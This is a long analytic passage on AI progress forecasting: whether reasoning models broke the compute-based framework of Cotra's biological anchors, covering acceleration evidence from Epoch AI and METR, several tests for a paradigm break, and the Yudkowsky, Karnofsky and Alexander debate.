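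Another explanation is that reasoning training did cause the change, but that the effect would fade once expanding reinforcement learning required a lot more compute. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as pretraining for o3, and between 10% and 100% as much for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. If the change came only from expanding reinforcement learning with little added compute, progress should have slowed in 2026. But the best score on the index rose from 154 in November 2025 to 166 in September 2026, or about 15 points a year. Better reinforcement learning methods may have extended the gains, or the later gains may have had another cause.

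The measures may also exaggerate the change because they favour tasks whose answers a program can check. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in the index, METR's horizons and a combined score for maths benchmarks, but none in WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

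WeirdML doesn't quite fit that explanation, because a program scores it too. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on such conditions. If so, the speed-up may be limited to the kinds of work developers train for, which are only some of the tasks a program can check. The evidence is thin, since WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

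METR's revision shows that the choice of tasks can greatly affect its estimates. For the same models, the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The revision made the acceleration look larger, but the old tasks also give a much shorter doubling time since 2024 than over the full series.

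The index has a related weakness. Its points are units of a statistical model, and nobody can check that a point at 160 represents as much progress as one at 120. Both series also rely heavily on programming tasks, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### A jump or a faster rate

A new method could cause a one-time jump, a lasting increase in the rate of progress or a temporary one. In this invented example, a score had been rising by 8 points a year and stood at 100 when the method arrived. The jump adds 8 points, and the faster rate is 16 points a year.

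| | At the start | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 |
| One-time jump | 108 | 112 | 116 | 120 | 124 |
| Faster rate for one year | 100 | 108 | 116 | 120 | 124 |
| Lasting faster rate | 100 | 108 | 116 | 124 | 132 |

After one year, all three kinds of change produce the same score. After two years, the lasting increase produces a different score, but the jump and the temporary increase again produce the same one and can be distinguished only by their earlier results. A forecaster who extends a line from the starting score of 100 through the one-year score of 116 would predict 132 at two years, which is correct only for the lasting increase.

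A one-time jump alone does not fit the two years of actual scores since o1. If progress had returned after o1 to its old rate of 8.3 points a year, the best score in September 2026 would have been about 157 instead of 166.

Epoch AI found a jump and then a steeper trend by comparing eight kinds of curve. It fitted each curve to the earlier results and checked how well the curve predicted the later ones. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, but several curves that steepen gradually did nearly as well. The data to late 2026 therefore favour a jump followed by a faster rate that has lasted at least two years, but they can't rule out a temporary increase that has yet to end.

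### Anthropic's later speed-up

The steady trend at the frontier combines the progress of companies that sped up at different times. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and they then passed OpenAI's to take the lead.

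METR studied this later change from inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on the company's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, with a lot of uncertainty. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster.

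nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is the main cause. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, and Anthropic's looks much the same, so both could be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic would have adopted later. This would also explain why each company sped up once and the frontier did not speed up twice. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation works only if the company greatly expanded this training later in the year.

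Outsiders can't settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra notes that the redacted evidence includes METR's reasons for crediting AI assistance.

A smaller dispute is about whether Anthropic's change was itself a jump. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate, could fit the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, found that a jump at Mythos also fits the full data well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times as steep as before.

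How long the faster rate will last depends on its cause. If METR is right, the gains from reasoning training may already have started to fade at the frontier, with AI-assisted research making up for the loss and keeping the index just as steady. If nostalgebraist is right, reasoning training can roughly double a company's rate of progress for at least a year or two, and companies that adopt it later can expect a similar gain.

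### Two meanings of "horizon"

METR's time horizon is easy to confuse with Cotra's effective horizon length, H. The time horizon describes how long a person would take to do the tasks a finished model can complete, while H is the time between useful signals during training. A model trained only to predict the next word has an H of about a second or less, but it may still complete a task that would take a person several minutes.

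On METR's newer tasks, the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of 61. If H had risen by the same factor, Cotra's formula would require 61 times more training compute for a model of the same size, but Epoch AI estimates that training compute only about tripled. A smaller network could explain part of the difference. The rest would mean that models learned to complete longer tasks without proportionally longer training feedback, which favours the short-horizon anchors.

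Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, draws nearly the opposite conclusion because he treats the two horizons as one. He argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's "seconds" anchor, since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not transformative. But under that anchor, feedback every few seconds is enough to train a transformative model, given about 10³¹ FLOP. Grok 4, one of the largest training runs in Epoch AI's data, used about 20,000 times less, so nobody has tested the anchor yet.

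Alexander also writes that the 2024 change was "on a parameter Cotra wasn't measuring" and was probably too small to explain much of her error. Her model does lack a variable for the length of tasks an AI can complete. But the Epoch Capabilities Index also changed pace, and in the model behind it, capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If the index gained twice as many points a year, the logarithm of effective compute would be growing twice as fast, and Cotra's forecast depends on that growth rate.

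Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, reasons similarly in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She estimates that if overall progress doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. With the figures Crox took from Epoch AI, doubling the pace would raise growth in effective compute from 10.7x a year to about 115x. Physical compute would still grow 3.6x a year, so algorithmic progress would have to rise from 3x a year to about 32x.

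Alexander's point about size holds for the period so far. Two years at double the pace add a factor of about 115, or two orders of magnitude, while the simplified forecast required more than ten orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and 10³⁴ FLOP. But if the faster rate lasts, it will halve the remaining time.

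## Tests for calling an advance a paradigm break

Whether reasoning training broke the old paradigm depends partly on what "paradigm" means, and forecasters use the word in incompatible ways. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) count paradigm shifts, such as the switch from game-playing agents to large language models, as algorithmic progress. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) describes a major paradigm shift as one that brings "massive progress without significant increases in effective compute". The same advance could therefore count as algorithmic progress under the first definition but not the second.

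*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) counts inference scaling and reinforcement learning after pretraining as part of the current paradigm. It reserves the term paradigm break for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures. This definition depends on how new a method is, so a forecaster can't use it to determine whether a compute-based estimate still works.

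The argument over Cotra's report also involves different tests. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, judges her framework by whether improvements are still measurable in "effective FLOPs". Yudkowsky asked whether old methods could have matched new ones with a modest increase in compute. An advance can satisfy Alexander's test and fail Yudkowsky's, so it helps to state each possible test separately.

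### No multiplier on compute matches it

On this test, an advance is a break if no increase in training compute would let the old method match the new one. Applying the test requires the same kind of curve as estimating a compute-equivalent gain. To let the gain vary with scale, Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. If f(C) is finite at the relevant scale, the advance is not a break.

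A multiplier that varies with scale should not be enough to call an advance a paradigm break, because a forecaster can still use the multiplier by stating the scale it applies to.

Even the strict version gives odd results. A program could play perfect Go by examining every possible position, of which there are about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰. Because the multiplier is finite, better methods for Go would not count as a break, even though no computer could ever supply that much compute. Yet a minor fix, the more precise arithmetic that raised the performance ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, would pass if the test counted only reinforcement-learning compute. Nobody would call that fix a paradigm break.

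The result can also depend on the target score. The multiplier may be small at a score both methods reach easily, enormous just below the old method's ceiling, and undefined above it. It also matters which method's curve is used to measure progress. Suppose each doubling of compute with a new method adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase did with the old one. A developer who then uses eight times as much compute makes progress equivalent to a billionfold increase in compute on the old curve, but only an eightfold increase on the new one.

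### Progress leaves the historical range

A second possible condition is that the advance produces faster progress than any in the historical record. To apply it, a researcher has to choose a measure, fit a trend to earlier results and decide how large a departure from it counts. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a study of sudden jumps in past technologies, measures each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate.

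If an advance must equal ten years of earlier progress to count as a paradigm break, a tenfold gain in training efficiency just qualifies if compute requirements had been halving every three years, as Cotra assumed for her short-horizon anchor. If efficiency had been improving 3x a year, the same gain is worth only about two years. A defender of compute-based forecasts can make the test almost impossible to pass by using the full range of published estimates of that rate, which Epoch AI puts at about 1.1x to 300x a year.

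Whether an advance looks like a break also depends on the shape of the trend it is compared with. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships. It was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself rises. Even a real departure from the trend may come from building something much bigger, without any new method.

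The test can also miss new methods that keep an old trend going. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that new paradigms have been useful because they let scaling continue after older ones stopped converting scale into results efficiently. If so, a series of paradigm breaks could look like a straight line on a chart.

### A different input limits progress

An advance might also count as a break if progress comes to depend mainly on a different input. For Cotra's forecast, this would happen if the supply of training environments, rather than compute, began to determine how fast AI improves.

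To apply the test, a researcher would estimate how much doubling each input would speed up progress, before and after the advance. This is difficult because the inputs usually grow together. In a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the researcher Carl Shulman points out that if compute and labour had grown in perfect step, no one could tell from their history which contributed more. He suggests using other evidence, such as experiments that run old and new software on old and new hardware. He thinks forecasts should include compute, labour and time, but give compute the most attention because it has grown by many more orders of magnitude than labour.

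A limit can change without a new method. Developers may use up the available text, which would be a problem for the forecast but not a paradigm break. The result of this test also depends on how finely the researcher divides the inputs. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have started to match and overtake general pretraining in compute use. This counts as a change only if the researcher treats pretraining compute and reinforcement-learning compute as separate inputs.

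### Old methods could not have got there

Yudkowsky's test is whether the old methods could have produced the result at any affordable scale. He argued that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress implied that researchers could have matched GPT-2 with pre-transformer methods and about twice the compute. It also implied that they could have built a professional-level Go program with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He expected readers to find both claims absurd.

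Yudkowsky's GPT-2 example is good evidence against a slow, steady rate, but it doesn't show that older methods could not have matched GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 77x advantage over the LSTM for 2017, which is far more than 2x, but 77 times GPT-2's training cost is only about $3.3 million. Even if the advantage was several times larger at GPT-2's scale, a company could have paid for the LSTM version.

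In chess, the relative importance of hardware and software depends on the performance target. The AI researcher Paul Christiano compared Fritz, which won the computer chess championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a modern program. According to Astral Codex Ten, he found that modern software could have won the 1995 tournament with about 50 times less compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of much more than 1,000, so hardware looks more important for that target. If the target is the standard of play in 2015, software looks far more important, because the old programs can't scale up to that level.

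Christiano chose a version of Stockfish from before it used a neural network. Both programs relied on search and hand-written rules for evaluating positions, yet the older one still could not match the newer one. So twenty years of ordinary improvements can pass this test if the target is recent enough.

Mark Xu, another commenter, offered the explanation that each algorithm has an "effective compute regime", a range in which more compute improves it, with steeply diminishing returns above that range. A new algorithm may be only slightly better within the old range but keep improving far beyond it. On this view, most of the later progress comes from compute, even though the new algorithm made that compute usable. The AI-safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepted that this could justify biological anchors as upper bounds, but found it suspicious that one smooth relation between compute and performance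 would hold across very different algorithms.

The test also excludes savings on results that were already affordable. An advance that makes an expensive but affordable result 1,000 times cheaper could change a forecast a great deal without passing.

### The field changes what counts as a solution

This sense of "paradigm" comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used the word for several things, including the shared examples of good work from which scientists learn which problems matter and what counts as solving them. Most research is puzzle-solving within a paradigm. In a revolution, the field adopts new examples, and some of its old problems no longer seem worth solving. An advance is not a paradigm break in this sense if researchers continue to work on the same problems and judge solutions by the same standards.

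Evidence for a revolution in Kuhn's sense comes from the historical record, such as what researchers published, taught and gave prizes for. It doesn't measure the size of an improvement, so a field could go through such a revolution without much effect on a forecast.

Whether an advance counts as a paradigm break can also depend on which research community is judging it. Researchers who designed image-recognition features by hand could regard AlexNet as a revolution in 2012, while neural-network researchers could regard it as a larger version of networks they had been training since the 1980s. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander presents the history of AI as an evolutionary tree with six landmarks, from the first neural networks in the 1950s to inference scaling in 2024. He estimates the wait for another advance from the time since the last one of similar importance, which gives nine years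 for an advance like the transformer and sixteen for one like deep learning. If inference scaling counted as equally important, the same rule would give about two years.

### Cotra's mark of a breakthrough

Cotra's criterion is whether training a transformative model goes from "impossible" or "astronomically large" in difficulty to "broadly feasible". This resembles Yudkowsky's test, but the target is fixed, so nobody can change the answer by choosing an easier or harder achievement.

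The answer still depends on how far away that target was. In 2020, 1% of American GDP would have bought 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at Cotra's compute price. Dividing her median requirements by this amount gives the efficiency gain that would have made training affordable immediately.

| Anchor | Gain needed in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Short-horizon network | 500x |
| Medium-horizon network | 1.5 million x |
| Long-horizon network | 5 billion x |
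| Evolution | 5 trillion x |

A 500x gain would have been a breakthrough if the short-horizon anchor was right, but it would have been only a small part of the gain that the medium-horizon anchor required. All four gains are finite multipliers. An advance can therefore meet Cotra's criterion and still fit in the algorithmic-progress term, unless transformative AI had been impossible with any amount of compute.

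The criterion also needs a time limit, because steady progress over several decades can turn an astronomical cost into an affordable one, as Cotra forecasts. Nobody can apply the criterion with much confidence until someone trains a transformative model, because the true requirement is unknown.

### Three earlier cases

In the 2012 ImageNet competition, AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of images, while every other entry since the competition began in 2010 had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that this improvement did not exceed ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but it had only two earlier years of data for comparison. The result is sensitive to that rate, since a fall of 8.6 percentage points is about three and a half years of progress at 2.5 points a year, but 17 years at half a point a year. For the size of training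 runs, by contrast, Astral Codex Ten identifies a clear change in growth around 2010.

Deep learning also changed the inputs and the way researchers worked. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, recalled in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. It is less certain whether the old methods could have matched AlexNet. Kosoy doubted that support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, could match modern image recognition using the same training data, even with unlimited compute.

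The same algorithm can count as a paradigm break in one board game but not in another. Deep Blue, which combined search with evaluation rules chosen largely by people, beat the world chess champion in 1997, so superhuman chess did not require self-play. In Go, programs of that kind stayed far below professional level. AlphaZero learned both games through self-play, and the main limit shifted from the programmers' knowledge to the compute needed to play and learn from those games. Genewein and colleagues point out that adding compute to plain brute-force search fails even in chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

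Alexander uses powered flight to illustrate the kind of shift he thinks Yudkowsky had in mind, since nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could in 1920. Yet *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* argues that the key variable was an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and that the Wright brothers' motor was close to bird muscle in this respect. If so, someone could have forecast flight from a biological anchor and the trend in engines, much as Cotra forecasts transformative AI. The essay's author had the idea before looking up the figures, but already knew when aeroplanes had arrived. The Wrights also spent years learning to control gliders, so a light engine alone was not enough.

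The table applies all the tests to these cases. For flight, engine power takes the place of compute. Cotra's criterion here refers to each field's own goal instead of transformative AI.

| Test | Deep learning, 2012 | Self-play in board games | Powered flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No multiplier matches it | Probably passes, if training data stay the same | Fails, though the multiplier for Go is useless in practice | Passes against balloons, fails against underpowered aeroplanes |
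| Outside historical rates | Fails on error rate, may pass on training compute | Unclear | No earlier rate to compare |
| Different limiting input | Passes | Passes | Disputed |
| Out of reach of old methods | Probably passes | Passes in Go, fails in chess | Passes against balloons and gliders |
| Different problems and solutions | Passes | Partly, since winning is still the goal | Partly |
| Cotra's criterion | Fails, since image recognition already worked to some extent | Passes in Go, fails in chess | Passes |

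A test that requires an unprecedented rate of progress would probably exclude deep learning, which most people regard as a paradigm shift if anything in AI is. Kuhn's test is much easier to pass, but it has little bearing on forecast dates. For a compute-based forecast, the most useful test is whether the limiting input has changed. Such a forecast can still hold when methods are very new if compute remains the limiting input, as engine power may have been for flight.

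### The risk of an elastic term

After the fact, a forecaster can describe almost any advance as an efficiency gain. With unlimited compute, someone could rerun evolution or search every possible game of Go, so every new idea is in some sense a more efficient way to do something already possible. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a Victorian scientist who predicts space travel by extrapolating the size of ships until they are as large as the Moon. If someone objected that this ignores rockets, the scientist could reply that people can always stand a long enough ship on its end and climb into space, so rockets are just a more efficient kind of ship. If every advance counts as algorithmic progress in this way, no advance could be evidence against the framework.

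Yudkowsky's position has some of the same flexibility. He argued that if transformative AI arrived in 2040, it would come by a route Cotra did not know, and that if it arrived in 2025 by a known route, her model would also be wrong. Early arrival therefore counts against her model whether or not it involves a new paradigm.

In an account published in 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge theories that their supporters keep adjusting. He held that a research programme has a core that its supporters won't give up and auxiliary assumptions that they change when predictions fail. Such changes are normal. The programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain known results. The core of Cotra's framework is roughly that enough effective compute, in an amount that biology helps to estimate, will produce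 transformative AI. The rate of algorithmic progress is an auxiliary assumption.

Defenders can reply that a term with a fixed rate and limit is not elastic, because it can be proved wrong. Cotra's rate of about 30% a year was wrong, since Astral Codex Ten reports 200%. Her limits could also be proved wrong. If the medium-horizon requirement had fallen by 3x a year since 2020, any gains after 2026 would exceed the limit she set for it.

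A defender of compute-based forecasts could always claim that progress on existing models doesn't carry over to a transformative one. To rule out this defense, a forecaster would have to choose a measurable proxy in advance, specifying the benchmark, the baseline model and the method for converting scores into compute.

The range also has to be narrow enough that a measured gain could show it to be wrong. Epoch AI's informal 80% interval of 2x to 50x a year allows a total gain of 32x to about 310 million x over five years. Very few advances would fall outside that interval, though it may be an honest account of the uncertainty. A range of 2x to 5x a year would allow at most about 3,100x over five years, so a much larger measured gain would count against it.

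Replacing 30% with 200% after the data came in does not by itself make the programme progressive in Lakatos's sense, but the corrected models do make the new prediction that transformative AI will become affordable around 2030.

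## The two positions and their answers to each other

Most of the arguments over whether Cotra's framework can account for a change in methods are older than reasoning models. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky made the main ones in December 2021, almost three years before OpenAI released o1. New evidence from reasoning models favours each side on different points.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the parameters

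Yudkowsky set out his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imagined dialogues with past and present forecasters. He thinks when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Growth in computing power is easy to graph, but progress in knowledge is much harder, and he thinks we know almost nothing about how one trades off against the other.

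Yudkowsky compares Cotra's forecast to a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could get a date from it without knowing today's minimum. In Cotra's forecast, the unknown starting value is the 2020 training requirement, and Yudkowsky did not believe her estimate of it at all. He thought that giving it a wide probability distribution didn't help, because the distribution only combined several guesses at the wrong quantity.

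His most specific objection was that the first successful design might not have the properties Cotra was estimating. For example, a design with a major component that isn't a neural network might not fit her formula. He pointed out that Hans Moravec had run into this problem when he forecast in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. At the time, programmers wrote a chess program and ran it without training it. Spending millions of times more computation on training than on use became normal only with deep learning, so Moravec couldn't have known to include it.

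This is the nearest Yudkowsky came to describing reasoning models. Inference scaling moves some computation back from training to use, and Cotra's formula has no variable for that. But reasoning models have everything else she estimated. They are neural networks with parameters, and developers train them with countable units of feedback. Reasoning models are therefore a weak example of his objection, though it may still turn out to be right about the first transformative system.

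### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky mainly answered, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, that Cotra had not assumed developers would use deep learning, since her estimate allows for any cheaper route. He also thought Yudkowsky was too confident that a new route would come soon. Deep learning had produced most breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and Karnofsky suspected that researchers had changed paradigms more often before 2012 because they were making less progress. His doubt that a new route would come soon has held up so far, because developers still train reasoning models with gradient-based methods on neural networks.

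They also disagreed about whether a brain's use of computation is relevant. Yudkowsky noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and that nobody would forecast AI from the date when computers could draw 20 watts. He thought computation was no better as a yardstick, because brains and AI systems use it so differently. Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI performance improved steadily with useful power, AI showed insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption, and there were no better measure. He thought computation came close to meeting these conditions.

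In the comments, the researcher Adam Shimi read Yudkowsky as arguing more generally that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in different ways, so anyone who uses the computation needed for one search to predict the computation needed for the other has to show that the two are connected. Karnofsky answered that this difference does not refute a guess that human researchers will need no more computation than evolution did. He thought people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution had. This is a good defence of an upper bound, which only requires people to do no worse than evolution, but a much weaker defence of a central estimate, which is how Cotra decided to use her result.

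Even as an upper bound, the estimate holds only if the compute-heavy route would work. Yudkowsky doubted that it would. Karnofsky thought it probably would, given an architecture "not too far off" from GPT and decades of further innovations and new training environments. Yudkowsky conceded that he couldn't consistently call the estimate predictably too high while denying that it was an upper bound. He ended up saying that he learned very little from the estimate and separately expected AI to arrive earlier.

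Karnofsky's reply therefore refutes the charge that Cotra ignored other routes, but it leaves open whether developers could find enough training data for the route she described. One commenter argued at the time that GPT-3's developers had been lucky, because written text supplies endless practice at predicting the next word and most skills have no such supply. Another answered that a company spending $10 billion on computation could spend $1 billion on 2,000 professionals who would build training environments for five years. Developers now buy environments in much this way, which supports the second commenter for work that a program can check, though the first commenter's worry still stands for work with slow or unclear feedback.

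### Whether the stall prediction can be scored

Yudkowsky also made a prediction that sounds testable. He suspected that if someone enlarged the exact GPT architecture to the size Cotra calculated for a human brain and trained it with 2021 techniques, its loss would level off not far beyond GPT-3, and it would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". GPT-4 did not exist yet, so he meant an imagined model one step above GPT-3.

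Nobody has run this experiment. Cotra's brain-sized network has about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3, and no training run with a public compute estimate has come near even her short-horizon requirement. Developers have also changed their methods, adding better data, mixture of experts, human feedback and, later, reasoning training.

The part about loss looks wrong over the range developers have tried. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scaling laws have mostly held. They could still fail at larger scales, but the levelling off that Yudkowsky expected not far beyond GPT-3 has not appeared.

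The part about behaviour is much harder to score, because pretraining and reasoning training advanced together. A better base model can look only slightly better when it answers directly and still be much easier to improve with reinforcement learning. Suppose one base model solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts and its successor does so in 10%. On a benchmark of such problems, the score rises by only nine points. But in a group of 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success, and so of a useful training signal, rises from 15% to 81%. After reasoning training the second model may be far ahead, and part of that lead would come from the better base model.

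Reasoning training may also improve models that answer without long reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, for example, learned partly from the output of an early version of R1. The continued improvement of such models is therefore weak evidence against a stall.

GPT-4.5, which had more pretraining than GPT-4 and no reasoning training, is probably the closest thing to a test of Yudkowsky's prediction about behaviour. Several reasoning models outperformed it, which suggests that reasoning training had become a better use of additional compute. But this result doesn't show that pretraining had stopped helping, and GPT-4.5 was nothing like a brain-sized network. The prediction is therefore unresolved, and critics shouldn't count the success of reasoning models as a confirmation.

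### What a requirement in 2020 methods means

Vanessa Kosoy raised a more basic problem in the discussion of these essays. She asked what it means to say that transformative AI needs a certain number of FLOP with 2020 algorithms, since those algorithms might never produce it without an astronomical amount. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, answered that about 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough. He referred her to an essay in which he had imagined what researchers in 2020 could build with a trillion times more computation, including OmegaStar, an enormous successor to AlphaStar. He asked anyone who thought 10³⁵ was too little to explain why such projects wouldn't be transformative.

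Kosoy replied that her question was about what the number meant, not its size. She saw no reason to expect a brain-sized network to perform like a brain, or to expect the cost of future algorithms to have any fixed relation to the cost of present ones. Kokotajlo agreed that forecasters should not put too much weight on the brain-sized network, but he thought that Cotra's framework didn't require them to and that the network was still a reasonable anchor.

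His answer gives the requirement a meaning, in line with Cotra's definition of 2020 methods. Nobody can measure the requirement, but people can argue about it by describing projects and looking for obstacles, as he did.

The framework doesn't remove Kosoy's doubt about future algorithms. If the true requirement with 2020 methods were 10⁶⁰ FLOP and a new idea reduced it to 10³⁰, the framework would count that as a 10³⁰-fold gain from algorithmic progress, but no earlier trend would have predicted it. The framework gives useful dates only if the 2020 requirement is within reach of the trend, as Kokotajlo's figure of 10³⁵ FLOP is. Starting from GPT-3's training run, effective compute would reach that figure in about 2041 at the 3.6x a year that Cotra and Davidson expected, or in about 2031 at the 10.7x that Epoch AI measured.

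Reasoning models weaken Kosoy's objection a little, because most of the ingredients of reasoning training existed in 2020. They are an example of large gains from ideas already available, which Kokotajlo's argument needed.

### Alexander's defence

Scott Alexander gives the fullest recent defence in Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review. He attributes Cotra's late date mainly to the rate of algorithmic progress she assumed, and thinks the rest of her model did well. He finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. He also finds that the difference between horizons matters little when the forecast spans about twelve orders of magnitude.

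Alexander gives some credit to a critique by nostalgebraist, which also predates reasoning models. In it, nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist picked the wrong parameter but was right that one or two inputs could decide the result. nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost in passing, that the algorithmic-progress forecast was based on a single paper about image classifiers.

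Alexander's verdict on Yudkowsky is mixed. He reads Yudkowsky as predicting a paradigm change that no forecaster could fit into algorithmic progress, and he finds that no such change has happened. He calls the arrival of inference scaling in 2024 "interesting and relevant" but doesn't think it was large enough to count. However, Yudkowsky had also reasoned that if deep learning was going to succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would find something faster before then. AI would therefore come early, whether through deep learning or through something that replaced it. Alexander thinks deep learning has succeeded quickly, and that Yudkowsky was therefore right to expect an earlier date.

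Alexander may be holding Yudkowsky to a stronger claim than he made. Yudkowsky wrote that even a "relatively small paradigm shift" within deep learning, such as a much better version of mixture of experts, would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it cut compute requirements faster than the halving every two years that she assumed. At 3x a year, ordinary progress cuts them ninefold in two years. By that standard, ordinary progress alone made her calculation obsolete, and a tenfold gain from reasoning training would also have been enough.

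Yudkowsky judges the date the calculation produced, which was wrong. Alexander asks whether forecasters can repair the calculation by changing a number, and so far they can.

### Replies to the review

The best reply to Alexander is that reasoning models changed how capability grows with training compute, which is the relationship Cotra relied on. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before, but GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4 and was still a large improvement. A critic can accept that reasoning models were a smaller conceptual change than the transformer and still think they explain much of the recent speed of progress.

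GPT-5 came out 2.4 years after GPT-4. At Alexander's corrected growth rate of 10.7x a year, effective compute should have grown roughly 300-fold in that time. If it did, and training compute only tripled, better methods must account for the remaining factor of about 100. That is nearly 7x a year, compared with Alexander's corrected figure of 3x. The corrected forecast can therefore give a sensible date and still be wrong about where recent progress came from.

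Defenders answer that thinking time gave developers a one-time gain of perhaps two years of progress almost for free, and that this can't continue because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. This adapts Ord's objection about running costs to defend Cotra. It hasn't fitted the evidence well so far, because the faster pace has lasted two years, which a single jump can't explain, and inference prices have kept falling. The critics have the stronger argument about the recent pace, but Alexander is still right that reasoning models arrived too late to explain most of Cotra's error.

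Another reply concerns the method of multiplying several rough guesses. The result can be surprisingly accurate if each guess is at least roughly connected to the facts, because the errors partly cancel. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. Critics doubt that an anchor like evolution meets this condition, since most of the computation takes place in the nervous systems of tiny worms. They are not reassured that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, because two bad estimates can do that without being evidence for the one in the middle. Alexander accepts that Cotra's success with the anchors may have been luck.

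Some critics also suspect that social pressure influenced the result. They think that if Cotra had started with a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander doubts this, because she had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress and little freedom in how to use it. Without her downward adjustment, the study's rate of 1.7x a year would have moved the simplified forecast for 10³⁴ FLOP only from 2039 to 2036. That small difference supports Alexander on this input, but it doesn't rule out pressure on her other choices, such as the weights on the anchors.

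### Critics who see a new source of progress

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that November that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference a month later, he predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. In a 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said he thought the field was returning to an age of research.

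His argument counts against the claim that Cotra's estimate is an upper bound. If developers run out of text long before they reach the training requirement, being able to afford the computation won't be enough. The defenders' best answer is that her estimate never depended on internet text, and that verifiers and purchased environments can supply other data. Kokotajlo argued similarly, years before reasoning models, that someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can still use Cotra's framework by setting the 2020 requirement very high and letting it fall as developers collect better data.

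A forecaster can always make that adjustment, but the forecast then becomes a prediction of the supply of data, expressed in FLOP, and no longer depends much on trends in chip prices and spending. Sutskever's argument therefore holds where data is slow to obtain, but not where developers can buy it or generate it with more computation.

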